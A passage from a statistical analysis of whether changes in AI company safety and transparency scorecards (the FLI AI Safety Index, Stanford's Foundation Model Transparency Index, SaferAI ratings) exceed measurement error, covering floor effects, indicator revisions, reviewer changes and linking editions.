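If the indicators are a sample from a wider field of safety practices, selecting them adds error, just as selecting reviewers does. The Future of Life Institute seems to accept this when it describes its indicators as "a subset of important practices" for which meaningful evidence exists. The opposing view is that the indicators define what the index measures, so selecting them adds no error. A consumer price index, for example, tracks the cost of a chosen basket of goods, and the choice of basket is not usually treated as random error. Wan and colleagues come closer to this view, calling transparency "a nebulous concept" and presenting the Transparency Index's indicators as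 a way to make it concrete.

Sijtsma observes that psychologists often end up in the same position by default. When they lack a good theory of what they want to measure, the items they happen to write largely define it. He considers this a weakness because researchers can then show how scores relate to one another without knowing what the scores mean.

The disagreement has a large effect on the Transparency Index's margin of error. If a company satisfied half of all the disclosure indicators that anyone might reasonably propose, and the team drew 100 of them at random, the company's total would have a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points, compared with only about 1.6 points from coders' disagreements. Because a real index covers fixed topics, its sampling error should be smaller than 5 points, but it could still easily exceed the coder error.

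Keeping the same indicators in both editions removes only part of this error from a change score, because a company may improve some practices while neglecting others. Suppose half of all a company's practices improve by one grade point and the other half get worse by one, so the average stays the same. In an index with the AI Safety Index's domain sizes and even weights, the change score would have a standard error of 0.18, so chance alone could produce a rise or fall of up to about 0.35. Meta's rise of 0.22 and Z.ai's fall of 0.24 are within that range, even before allowing for disagreement between reviewers, while the falls at xAI and DeepSeek are outside it.

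Both positions are extremes. If the indicators in a domain covered half of the practices that matter there, this sampling error would be about 30% smaller, and if they covered all of them, it would disappear. How much of the field an index covers is a matter of judgement.

Whether to treat the indicators as a sample should depend on what someone wants to conclude. The statement that OpenAI earned 14 fewer points on the Transparency Index is only about the listed indicators, so their selection adds no error. The Future of Life Institute makes a broader claim when it presents its index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI. A headline that a company has become less safe is also about practices outside the list. For these conclusions, the indicators are a nonrandom sample. The institute picks practices with public evidence, and companies can see which practices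 count, so a company that worked only on those would improve its score by more than its safety.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when many of those being measured get the lowest possible score, so the scale can't distinguish between them or show that any have got worse. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top. A common rule of thumb in health research is that either effect is substantial if at least 15% of people get the lowest or highest possible score. *Validation of the German version of the Kujala score*, for example, applies a 15% threshold to a questionnaire for patients with unstable kneecaps.

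The rule is crude with only nine companies, because one company with the lowest possible score makes up 11% of the group and two make up 22%. Most of the AI Safety Index's domains are well past the threshold anyway, if an F counts as the lowest possible grade.

| Domain | Companies with an F in July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Safety | 6 | 67% |
| Risk Assessment | 4 | 44% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 44% |
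| Current Harms | 2 | 22% |
| Safety Frameworks | 2 | 22% |
| Information Sharing | 0 | 0% |

No company is close to the top. The highest domain grade is Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing, and the scale goes up to A+.

An F covers every score below 0.7, where a D− begins. Three companies got an overall F in July, with scores from 0.33 to 0.65. A domain score could therefore fall from 0.69 to 0 without changing the published letter. In Existential Safety, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral could each abandon any work they still do and keep their F.

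Some companies' scores have little room to fall. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D− in Information Sharing. If the institute rounds domain scores down to the nearest letter grade, Mistral's overall score of 0.33 means it averaged about 0.2 to 0.26 in the five failed domains. Since the lowest grade above an F is worth 0.7, at least six in ten of the reviewers' grades in those domains were probably Fs, the lowest possible grade.

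Mistral's composite can fall by at most 0.33 points. The smallest detectable change is 0.60 at a reliability of 0.90 and 0.42 at 0.95, so Mistral could give up every safety practice it has without a reliably detectable decline in its score. DeepSeek's composite, at 0.47, could fall by a detectable amount only at the higher reliability. It has dropped 0.55 points from 1.02 in December. Even if the company's practices deteriorated just as much again, the next edition could not record another fall of that size, because only 0.47 points remain.

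Most companies scored at or near zero on some of SaferAI's individual criteria. The median company scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A score of zero cannot fall, so at most companies these criteria can show improvement but not decline. The overall scores have more room to fall because they combine 65 criteria. Even Cohere, which had the lowest overall score at 8%, could lose more than twice the smallest detectable change, estimated earlier at 3.4 points on the assumption that errors on the criteria are independent.

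The lowest total on the Transparency Index is 14, but some companies score zero on individual topics. Stanford CRFM reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, so their scores on those indicators cannot fall.

IBM is the main example of a score near the ceiling. It has 95 of the 100 points, so it can gain at most five. Coder error alone puts the threshold for a reliable change at about 4.9 points, so IBM would need a perfect score to show a reliable improvement. Each one-point indicator also has its own ceiling. A company that already meets the criterion gets no extra credit for disclosing more, and its score stays the same if it later cuts its disclosure back to the minimum.

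Scores for pledges reach the top of the scale quickly. Several of the AI Safety Index's Information Sharing indicators record whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme, such as the safety commitments from the Seoul summit. A company can sign only once, and when nearly all companies have signed, the indicator no longer distinguishes between them. It may still detect a company that withdraws. Publishers can adopt stricter indicators so that scores have room to rise, but that makes editions harder to compare.

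### SaferAI's "peer ceiling"

Stelling and colleagues use "ceiling" in a different sense. Their "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. It is 54%, three times the median of 18%.

| Dimension | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
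| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The scale ends at 100%, so a score of 54% would leave plenty of room for improvement. A company could also exceed the peer ceiling by making a stronger commitment than any of its competitors, which would raise the ceiling. The ceiling would fall if the only company with a strong commitment withdrew it. An advantage of using the peer ceiling as a target is that at least one company has already made each of the commitments it includes.

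The peer ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because the best of twelve scores is more likely than the others to contain an error that raised it. If all twelve companies had the same true score on a criterion and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 16 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because companies differ a lot on many criteria. Adding companies to the ratings can raise the peer ceiling but never lower it, so a higher figure in a later edition would not by itself show that the industry's best practices had improved.

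### Why error differs along the scale

The thresholds for the AI Safety Index assume that every company's score has the same standard error, which is unlikely near the bottom of the scale. If a company has no safety framework, all the reviewers can easily agree on an F, and a second panel would give the same grade, so the score has very little error. But the score is also a poor measure of how far the company is from having an adequate framework, or of whether it has moved closer.

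Item response theory separates the error in a score from the uncertainty about the quality behind it. It is a family of statistical models in which each person has an underlying level of some trait and each item has a difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of earning a point depends only on the gap between the two:

chance of earning the point = e^(level − difficulty) ÷ (1 + e^(level − difficulty))

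A company whose level equals an indicator's difficulty has a 50% chance of earning the point. Each indicator provides p × (1 − p) units of information about a company's level, where p is the company's chance of earning that indicator's point. The standard error of the estimated level is 1 ÷ √(total information), where the total is the sum across all indicators. An indicator that a company is almost certain to fail therefore provides very little information about its level.

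Suppose a scorecard has ten one-point indicators, all with a difficulty of 0:

| Company's level | Chance of earning each point | Expected total | Standard error of the total | Standard error of the estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 27% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| −2 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| −3 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.49 |

As a company's level falls, its total becomes more predictable, but the estimate of its level becomes less precise. A company that improves from −1 to 0 gains 2.3 points on average, while one that improves from −3 to −2, an equal step in the model, gains only 0.7. The error is also smaller for the lower company, but it shrinks proportionally less than the gain. The lower company's gain is therefore 0.6 times the standard error of the difference, compared with 1.1 times for the company that started at −1.

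Easier indicators would reduce measurement error for the weakest companies. If five of the ten had a difficulty of −3 instead, the standard error for a company at that level would drop from 1.49 to 0.82, but for a company at 0 it would rise from 0.63 to 0.82. To track its weakest companies, an index could include, for example, an indicator of whether a company has published any safety evaluation.

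Precision also varies across the range of scores in real questionnaires. *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form* reports that a 30-item questionnaire had a reliability of 0.92 over most of the range, but only 0.80 for people 2.8 standard deviations above the average. For a 12-item version, the figures were 0.86 and 0.67. The standard error was therefore more than 50% larger at the high end in both versions.

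These differences affect who counts as changed. *Using Item Response Theory to Identify Responders to Treatment* compared classical and item response methods on patients' emotional distress scores. Patients who counted as changed under both methods had moved by about 12 points on average. Others had moved by only 7 or 8 points on average and counted as changed only under the classical method, because its single standard error was too small for them. The classical method can also miss real change. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* found more people with reliable change when it used item response theory, mainly because the standard error was smaller in the part of the scale where the test was most precise.

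Jabrayilov, Emons and Sijtsma (2016), in *Comparison of classical test theory and item response theory in individual change assessment*, found that item response theory was better at detecting individual change in tests with at least 20 items, while classical test theory was generally better for shorter tests. The AI Safety Index's domains each have too few indicators for item response theory. The 37 indicators together would be enough, but reviewers do not score them separately, so there are no item scores to analyse.

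The Transparency Index and SaferAI's ratings do have enough indicators (100 and 65) and publish the score for each one, but they cover too few companies. The model has to estimate each indicator's difficulty, and if no company satisfies an indicator, its difficulty could be anything above a certain level. In the Transparency Index's first edition, 18 of the 100 indicators were not satisfied by any company. Even if the companies' levels were already known, the margin of error for each difficulty would be at least ±1.1 with 13 companies, which is more than the distance between adjacent rows in the table above.

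A simpler approach is to let the standard error vary without modelling each indicator. Lek and Van De Schoot compare three options for tests: one standard error for everyone, one for each person, and one for each group of comparable people. A single standard error can be wrong for many people, while individual ones rest on very little data. The group option seems the most practical for the AI Safety Index. The institute could pool the reviewers' disagreements about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to get one standard error, and those about the six lower-scoring companies to get another. The leaders' threshold would then depend on how much reviewers disagree about them. For a company such as Mistral, even an accurate threshold could not reveal a decline below zero, so readers would have to look for one in the evidence itself.

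## Changes in the indicators, the evidence and the panel between editions

The thresholds calculated so far apply only if both editions of a scorecard measure the same thing in the same way. But publishers rewrite indicators, collect evidence differently and change their reviewers between editions. Each of these changes can move a company's score more than disagreement between coders would.

### The Transparency Index from 2023 to 2025

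The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) interpreted the fall as a loss of transparency, but noted that the criteria had changed. The table shows the nine companies with scores in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
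|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |

The 2024 figure for AI21 Labs is a range because Stanford CRFM says only that the company lost fewer than 10 points.

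The method changed with each new edition, so scores from successive editions are not directly comparable. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators but different evidence. In 2023 the index team searched for public information itself, and in 2024 it required every company to submit a report. The 2025 edition changed most of the indicators, and fewer companies wrote their own reports, with only 7 of 23 submitting one, compared with 14 of the 19 that the team contacted in 2024.

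Wan and colleagues kept nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones by modifying, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 new ones. Some revisions made points harder to earn. A company could previously get a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the last stage of training. To earn a point for a reproducible evaluation, it has to publish the code and prompts. Other revisions made points easier to earn, such as those that require a company to name only its five largest sources for several kinds of training data.

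Nobody has published scores for the same evidence under both sets of indicators, so we can only estimate how changing the indicators affects a company's total. Suppose the team swapped 55 old indicators for 55 new ones, and a company had an independent 50% chance of satisfying each. The swap would add 2 × 55 × 0.25 = 27.5 to the variance of the company's change. Coder error, which alone gave a threshold of about 5 points, adds another 6.3 to the variance. The smallest detectable change is then 1.96 × √33.8 = 11.4 points. If the 36 derived indicators differ from their predecessors as much as new ones would, the smallest detectable change rises to 14.1 points.

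Those thresholds allow for chance in the choice of indicators but not for a general rise in standards, which would lower most companies' totals. The median change among the nine companies was a loss of 5 or 6 points. If the typical company was as open in 2025 as in 2024, the stricter indicators lowered its score by roughly that much. But the median would be the same if the new indicators were no harder and the typical company had become less open.

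### What each company's fall can support

New indicators could easily have produced Amazon's fall of 2 points and Google's of 6, so the scores give no good reason to think that either company became less transparent. A change in who gathered the evidence doesn't explain the falls, because both companies wrote their own reports in both years. Google's 6-point fall is weaker evidence about the company than Stanford HAI's report that it was late in publishing a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which drew scrutiny from British lawmakers.

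Anthropic's fall of 5 points is even harder to interpret, because the company wrote its own report for 2024 and the index team wrote the one for 2025. In 2025, reports by companies averaged 54 points and reports by the team averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to companies disclosing facts that outsiders could not have found, or not easily. They add that companies that decline to write a report may also be less open in general.

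Six indicators help to separate the two explanations, because a company can satisfy them only with something already public, such as a change log or openly released model weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. If the others had trailed by the same proportion on all 100 indicators, they would have averaged 41 points instead of 25, so about 16 points of the 29-point gap might be due to who wrote the report. This estimate rests on only six indicators, and the effect on Anthropic was probably smaller because its staff responded extensively to the team's draft. Even so, Anthropic could have disclosed more in 2025 than in 2024 and still lost 5 points.

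OpenAI's 14-point fall is borderline because it exceeds the 11.4-point threshold but not the 14.1-point one. If stricter standards lowered every company's score by about 5 points, only about 9 points of the fall remain to be explained. The fall in the total score alone is weak evidence that OpenAI disclosed less.

Meta's 29-point fall is much stronger evidence. It is twice the higher threshold, and Meta wrote its own report both times. The company lost 8 points on the resources that go into a model, 13 on the model itself and 8 on its use after release. The new indicators didn't prevent large gains elsewhere, as IBM and Writer rose by 31 and 16 points. Stanford HAI also notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model in 2025. (Wan and colleagues give Meta's fall as 23 points in one passage, but that is its fall since 2023.)

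Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but the evidence that this reflects a real change is weaker than it is for Meta. Subtracting 5 points for stricter standards and 16 for the missing company report leaves a fall of 16 points, barely above the higher threshold. Mistral's flagship model also changed from the open-weight Mistral 7B to Medium 3, whose weights are not open. Mistral lost all 15 of its points for the resources that go into a model. The public certainly learned less about Medium 3 than about Mistral 7B, but that does not establish whether Mistral became less open about its models in general.

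### The nine unchanged indicators

Wan and colleagues say the most controlled comparison available is of the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators. They describe how the disclosures changed but don't report companies' scores on the nine. At the coders' overall disagreement rates, the smallest detectable change in such a score would be 1.5 points, so a company would have to gain or lose at least two of the nine indicators to exceed that threshold. The nine may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones the team saw no need to improve.

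The paper's specific examples of companies regressing are more informative because they compare what a company disclosed on the same subject in each year, although the indicator sometimes changed.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Training compute, energy use and carbon emissions | None of the three |
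| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as compute provider | Nothing |
| OpenAI | How it detects misuse and warns, suspends or bans users | Little beyond refusals of some image requests |
| Amazon | Version labels, notice of new versions and time to migrate | Only the stage of each model's life cycle |
| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |

All four companies wrote their own reports in both years, so a poor search by the index team cannot explain these losses. For OpenAI, the losses are evidence of a real change, which its total score alone does not provide. AI21 Labs still had the third-highest total in 2025, so even a company with a fairly high score can become less open on particular subjects. But Wan and colleagues selected these losses as examples and don't count how many disclosures each company added or withdrew, so the examples cannot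 establish the net change.

Most of these disclosures concern a single model, and a company has to repeat them for its next one. If it says less about the new model, it becomes less transparent even though it has withdrawn nothing. In 2024 several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. In 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed this for their final training runs.

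### Disclosure and safety practice

Much of the 2024 rise came from new information in the companies' reports, which provided it for an average of 16.6 indicators each. If all of it had earned points, it would account for about four-fifths of the 21-point rise in the average score. The true share is probably lower, because some of the information must have fallen short of the criteria. New information accounted for roughly half of the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer received.

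This was a real gain in disclosure, because anyone can now read the reports, but not necessarily a gain in safety practice. Several companies clarified in their reports that they used no human labour to create training data. A company that had never used such labour could gain points by saying so, without changing how it built its models.

The same problem affects indicators closer to safety. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their flagship model's weights from theft. Wan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration such protections. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about them. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures. The companies' security may also have improved, but the scores would be the same if it hadn't.

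A lost point is just as ambiguous. AI21 Labs, for example, may have used less energy to train its newer model than its older one. Some indicators require a company to follow a practice as well as disclose it. One requires companies to evaluate a model's risks before release and publish the results at release, and only four satisfied it in 2025. A company that loses this point has either stopped testing or stopped publishing its results on time, and the second is much less dangerous.

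Disclosure can still improve practice indirectly. Outsiders can criticise a weak safeguard only if they know about it, and some companies set up internal processes for transparency because of the 2024 index. To measure such effects, the team could ask when each newly disclosed practice began. A newly disclosed security measure would be evidence of a change in practice, rather than only of greater openness, if it started after the previous edition.

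### SaferAI's move from all documents to frameworks

In July 2025 TIME reported that SaferAI had given Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores than in October 2024, while xAI had risen from 0% to 18% and Meta from 14% to 22%. Chow reported that Anthropic's October grade was 2.2 out of five, or 44%, compared with 35% in July. Semafor wrote that Google DeepMind had scored twice as much as Meta in the first round, which would be about 28%, compared with 20% in July.

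After the first round, SaferAI stopped giving credit for anything outside the frameworks, though Semafor described that round as "the same analysis". Stelling and colleagues give the example of open-ended testing for unknown dangers, which Anthropic described in a 2022 paper. Under the new rule, that testing earns no credit unless Anthropic's framework commits the company to continuing it.

The narrower scope probably lowered scores most at companies that publish a lot of research but make few firm promises. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Google had scored low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. Google DeepMind's lower score is therefore poor evidence that its risk management got worse.

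The case for a real decline is stronger for Anthropic. Days before it released its Claude 4 models, the company removed a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models of that calibre. Anyone can verify this by comparing the two versions of the policy. It is unclear how many of the 9 points this change explains, and the researchers told TIME that their more detailed method accounted for some of the differences in scores.

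xAI's rise is easier to interpret than either fall. Campos said in 2024 that xAI had published barely anything about risk management, so it would have scored close to zero under the new rule too. It then published a draft framework, which was a real increase in written commitments. The final version, in August 2025, no longer contained the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded those thresholds in tests of its hacking abilities. The weaker final version may be the reason why xAI scored two points lower in the later paper than in the July 2025 release.

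SaferAI could separate the effects by applying its 65 criteria to the policies in force in October 2024. Stelling and colleagues say they now keep the method fixed, which should make later changes easier to interpret. They still have to choose which document to score. After Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, they continued to score its responsible scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. A company's score could fall if it moved commitments from the scored document to another, even though it had withdrawn none of them.

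### Revisions to the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index has changed less between its two latest editions. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators and added two to the Current Harms domain, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military uses of AI. If reviewers weighted the nine indicators in that domain evenly, the new ones would make up 1/27 of the composite. A company that scored one grade point lower on them than on the other seven would then lose 0.04 from its composite, more than the 0.03 that OpenAI lost. With even weights, the new indicators could lower a composite by at most 0.16, so they cannot explain the falls of more than half a point at xAI and DeepSeek. However, a reviewer especially concerned about military use could give that indicator more weight.

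Reviewers may also have applied different standards to the old indicators. In December, they complained that companies' outside evaluators were not truly independent. For July, the institute added survey questions about evaluators' financial, governance and commercial ties to the companies. An unchanged arrangement with an evaluator could therefore look worse in July because reviewers knew more about it. The institute also gave reviewers summaries of new American state laws, including California's SB 53, so a practice that seemed like voluntary leadership in December could look like legal compliance in July.

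The July panel had one new member, Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance at Oxford. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and he was one point stricter than the reviewer he replaced, every company's composite would fall by 0.14. That would account for the small falls at the three leading companies, but not for Meta's rise or xAI's half-point fall, unless he judged those two companies very differently from his predecessor. The institute could publish the change in each company's score among returning reviewers only, which would show how much of the change came from the new reviewer without revealing anyone's grades.

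xAI's score raises a different problem, because July 2026 was the first time since the index began that the company had failed to return the survey. Not replying is a form of conduct, since a company that stops answering questions about safety has become less open. But without the answers, reviewers may also have given xAI low grades for practices they simply couldn't see.

The missing survey answers could have a large effect on xAI's score. Of the survey's 35 questions, 16 concern whistleblowing policies, and others cover external testing and the monitoring of models inside the company. Suppose reviewers weighted indicators evenly and, without the survey, gave xAI an F instead of a D+ on the three whistleblowing indicators, two on external testing and one on internal monitoring. Its composite score would fall by 0.29. Going from an A to an F on the survey indicator itself would bring the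 total drop to 0.36, about two-thirds of the 0.52 that xAI lost. The real effect could be much smaller if other sources covered the same practices or if reviewers remembered xAI's earlier answers.

The opposite may have happened at another company. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies took part in the December survey. Five replied in July too, even though xAI had dropped out, so at least one of them had not replied in December. Anthropic and OpenAI replied both times, and Google DeepMind appears to have as well, which leaves Meta or Z.ai. If it was Meta, new evidence could explain part of its 0.22-point rise.

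The institute could publish two scores for any company that starts or stops answering its survey. One would use all the evidence, and the other would leave out survey answers in both editions, so that they could not cause a change in the score. For xAI, a large fall in the second score would point to worse practices, or at least to worse public evidence of them. If only the first score fell, the main change would be that xAI had stopped answering the survey.

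### Response shift

Clinical researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in what a score means to the person giving it. *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) describes how patients may rate their lives differently after an illness because their standards, values or ideas about quality of life have changed. These three kinds of response shift have counterparts in company scorecards.

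| Kind | A patient | A scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration: a change in standards | Calls a pain "mild" that seemed severe before a worse illness | A vague list of capabilities no longer earns a point |
| Reprioritisation: a change in what matters most | Cares more about family and less about mobility | A reviewer gives existential safety strategy more weight than in the last edition |
| Reconceptualisation: a change in what the concept includes | Comes to see independence as part of health | Military use becomes part of Current Harms |

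When SaferAI changed its scope, it also changed what it measured, from risk management as companies described it anywhere to risk management as they formally committed to it. Some of the 55 new transparency indicators cover new subjects, and others cover new details of old ones. xAI's missing survey and Anthropic's missing report are changes in the evidence, so they don't fit any of the three kinds of change.

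Unlike a patient's response shift, which is often unconscious and can be a welcome result of adapting to an illness, changes to indicators are usually deliberate. Publishers usually document them too, so outsiders can try to adjust the scores for them. Changes in reviewers' private standards are closer to a patient's response shift.

It isn't always clear whether a stricter standard should count as a distortion. Suppose a company keeps the same safeguards while its models become much better at hacking, and reviewers lower its grade. The decline is real if the index is meant to measure whether the safeguards are adequate for the company's models. If the index is meant to measure only what the company does, the lower grade reflects a change in the standard. The Future of Life Institute says that reviewers grade against absolute standards of performance, but this leaves open whether those standards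 should rise with the danger. An index's publisher needs to decide this so that readers can interpret its trends.

### Linking one edition to the next

Test publishers face the same problem whenever they replace old questions, and they usually solve it by keeping some of the old ones. Suppose a company's total on a 100-indicator scorecard falls from 60 to 44, and the two editions share 40 indicators. The company's score on the shared indicators falls from 26 to 24. A loss of 2 points in 40 is equivalent to 5 in 100, so most of the 16-point fall comes from the other 60 indicators. If coders disagree on a tenth of the indicators, the smallest detectable change on the shared ones is 2.8 points from coder error alone, so the 2-point loss is too small to show whether the company really changed.

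Common indicators are cheap to use, but they reveal nothing about the subjects that only one edition covers. A publisher can learn more by having coders score the old evidence under the new rules and the new evidence under the old ones:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the first edition | 60 | 47 |
| Evidence from the second edition | 56 | 44 |

The company's published score fell by 16 points, from 60 to 44, but 13 of those points came from the new rules, which reduced the score for the same evidence from 60 to 47. When both editions are scored under the new rules, the company fell by 3 points, from 47 to 44. Under the old rules, it fell by 4. A publisher should report both results, which differ slightly because each set of rules covers some practices that the other doesn't. Neither fall exceeds the 4.4-point threshold for coder error on 100 indicators, so a headline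 about a 16-point decline would have been wrong.

Researchers who study patients use a similar method, the "then-test", in which patients rate their earlier condition again after treatment, by their present standards. Its main weakness is that people misremember how they felt. Scorecard coders can work from the original documents, so memory is less of a problem, especially if they don't know which edition the evidence comes from.

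Old evidence may not answer new questions, because it was collected for the old ones. The Transparency Index's 2024 company reports did not have to address the 55 indicators added in 2025, so scoring those reports under the 2025 rules would make the companies look less open in 2024 than they were. That could hide a real decline. Scoring the 2025 reports on the old indicators would have the opposite bias. The best time to link two editions is while the team is still collecting evidence and can ask both sets of questions. For the nine companies in the table at the start of this section, including the 91 old indicators that the team did not keep would have added 819 scoring decisions to the 1,300 it made.

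Reviewers who grade Current Harms for the AI Safety Index could give each company two grades, one based on all nine indicators and one based only on the seven also used in the previous edition. The Future of Life Institute would publish the first as the current score and use the second to calculate the change since that edition.

None of this helps if reviewers become stricter. Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases that respondents rate along with their own, can detect such a shift. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004), people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers took account of how each group had rated the same imaginary people.

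For an index, the vignettes would describe imaginary companies whose practices stay the same in every edition. Suppose a panel scores two of them 2.0 and 1.0 in the first edition, and 1.8 and 0.8 in the second. The panel has apparently become 0.2 points stricter. If a real company's score falls from 2.31 to 2.05 between the same editions, its adjusted change is −0.26 + 0.20 = −0.06.

The correction removes a bias but adds random error, because the vignettes' grades contain error too. With a standard error of measurement of 0.15 for every real and imaginary company, the smallest detectable change rises from 0.42 to 0.51 with two vignettes and to 0.45 with six. The method depends on reviewers grading imaginary companies by the same standards as real ones. Reviewers who recognise a vignette might repeat their old grade from memory and conceal the shift, so the institute would need to change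 names and other superficial details each time. Vignettes also can't show what a real company left out of its report or survey, so for xAI the institute would still need to compare scores with and without the survey evidence.

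## Whether the industry as a whole has moved

A stricter panel lowers every company's score at once, so it is most misleading when someone uses the scores to judge the whole industry. The composites that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025 average 1.56, and those from July 2026 average 1.27. Before rounding, the fall is 0.28 points, nearly a full letter step. About two-fifths of it comes from a change in which companies the AI Safety Index covers, so a decline in the industry's safety practices can't explain all of it.

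### The effect of adding and dropping companies

Mistral joined the index in July with the lowest score, 0.33. Leaving it out raises the July average to 1.39, so its arrival accounts for 0.12 points of the fall. The remaining 0.16 is the average fall among the eight companies with scores in both editions. New arrivals distort the longer trend too:

| Edition | Average of all companies | Average of the six companies in every edition |
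|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.25 (6 companies) | 1.25 |
| July 2025 | 1.40 (7 companies) | 1.57 |
| December 2025 | 1.56 (8 companies) | 1.74 |
| July 2026 | 1.27 (9 companies) | 1.63 |

The average score of all companies is almost back to its 2024 level, but the average for the six companies in every edition (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai and xAI) is still 0.38 points above its 2024 level. The two averages differ because DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral joined with below-average scores. The six-company average is not a clean measure of progress either, because the institute revised its indicators after the first edition.

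The list of companies will probably change again. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten for capability when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for the July edition, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of DeepSeek's continuing research. If the next edition drops DeepSeek and every other score stays the same, the average will rise by 0.10. The institute could avoid such false trends by reporting the average change among companies that appear in both editions.

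### Independent and shared error

Averaging over companies reduces independent error but not shared error, such as that from a stricter panel. For an average of n companies:

standard error of the average = √(independent error² ÷ n + shared error²)

Suppose each score has an independent error of about 0.15 grade points. Each edition also has a shared error of about 0.10, because its panel is a little too strict or too lenient with every company. The table shows the smallest detectable change in the average score between two editions.

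| Number of companies | Independent error only | Independent and shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

A fall of 0.16 among eight companies would be just detectable if there were no shared error, but with shared error it would be too small to detect even if the index covered 100 companies.

The changes to the AI Safety Index's panel could easily have introduced a shared error. Robert Trager joined, and two of December's eight reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left. Suppose every reviewer graded every domain, the two who left graded two-thirds of a point higher than the six who stayed, and Trager graded like the average of those six. Every composite would then have fallen by 0.17, slightly more than the actual average fall, even if no company had changed. Nobody outside the institute knows how generously the departing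 reviewers graded.

### Testing the fall of 0.16

A paired t-test compares the average change with the spread of the individual changes. The eight changes average −0.164 and have a standard deviation of 0.263, so:

t = −0.164 ÷ (0.263 ÷ √8) = −1.76

If the true average change were zero, a t-statistic at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time (p = 0.12, 7 degrees of freedom). The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.38 to a rise of 0.06. A decline is more likely than an improvement, but the evidence is weak.

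The test treats the eight changes as independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution. Eight values are too few to check that shape, and without xAI and DeepSeek the average fall shrinks to only 0.04. Tests that don't assume a bell curve give slightly stronger evidence. Seven of the eight scores fell, and a split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also ranks the changes by size, gives a p-value of 0.08.

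The eight changes are probably not independent, because AI companies react to one another. The institute's reviewers noted that developers now make some safety requirements conditional on what their competitors do. If one company relaxes its requirements because another did, the eight changes provide less information than eight separate decisions would.

The t-test also treats the eight companies as a sample of a wider group of AI developers. For a conclusion about these eight alone, only measurement error matters, and the threshold for their average change is the single-company threshold divided by √8. This is 0.21 at a reliability of 0.90 and 0.15 at 0.95. The average fall exceeds plausible error if reliability is at least 0.94 and no error is shared across companies.

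Neither approach can detect a shift in the panel's standards. If the reviewers had been another 0.2 points stricter in July, the average fall would have been 0.36 and the spread of the changes would have stayed the same. The t-test would then have given a p of about 0.006, which most readers would take as strong evidence that the industry had declined.

The domain grades offer some clues about the cause. The table converts the letters for the eight companies into numbers and averages them.

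| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.70 | 1.11 | −0.59 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.50 | 1.09 | −0.41 |
| Information Sharing | 2.01 | 1.71 | −0.30 |
| Current Harms | 1.36 | 1.44 | +0.08 |
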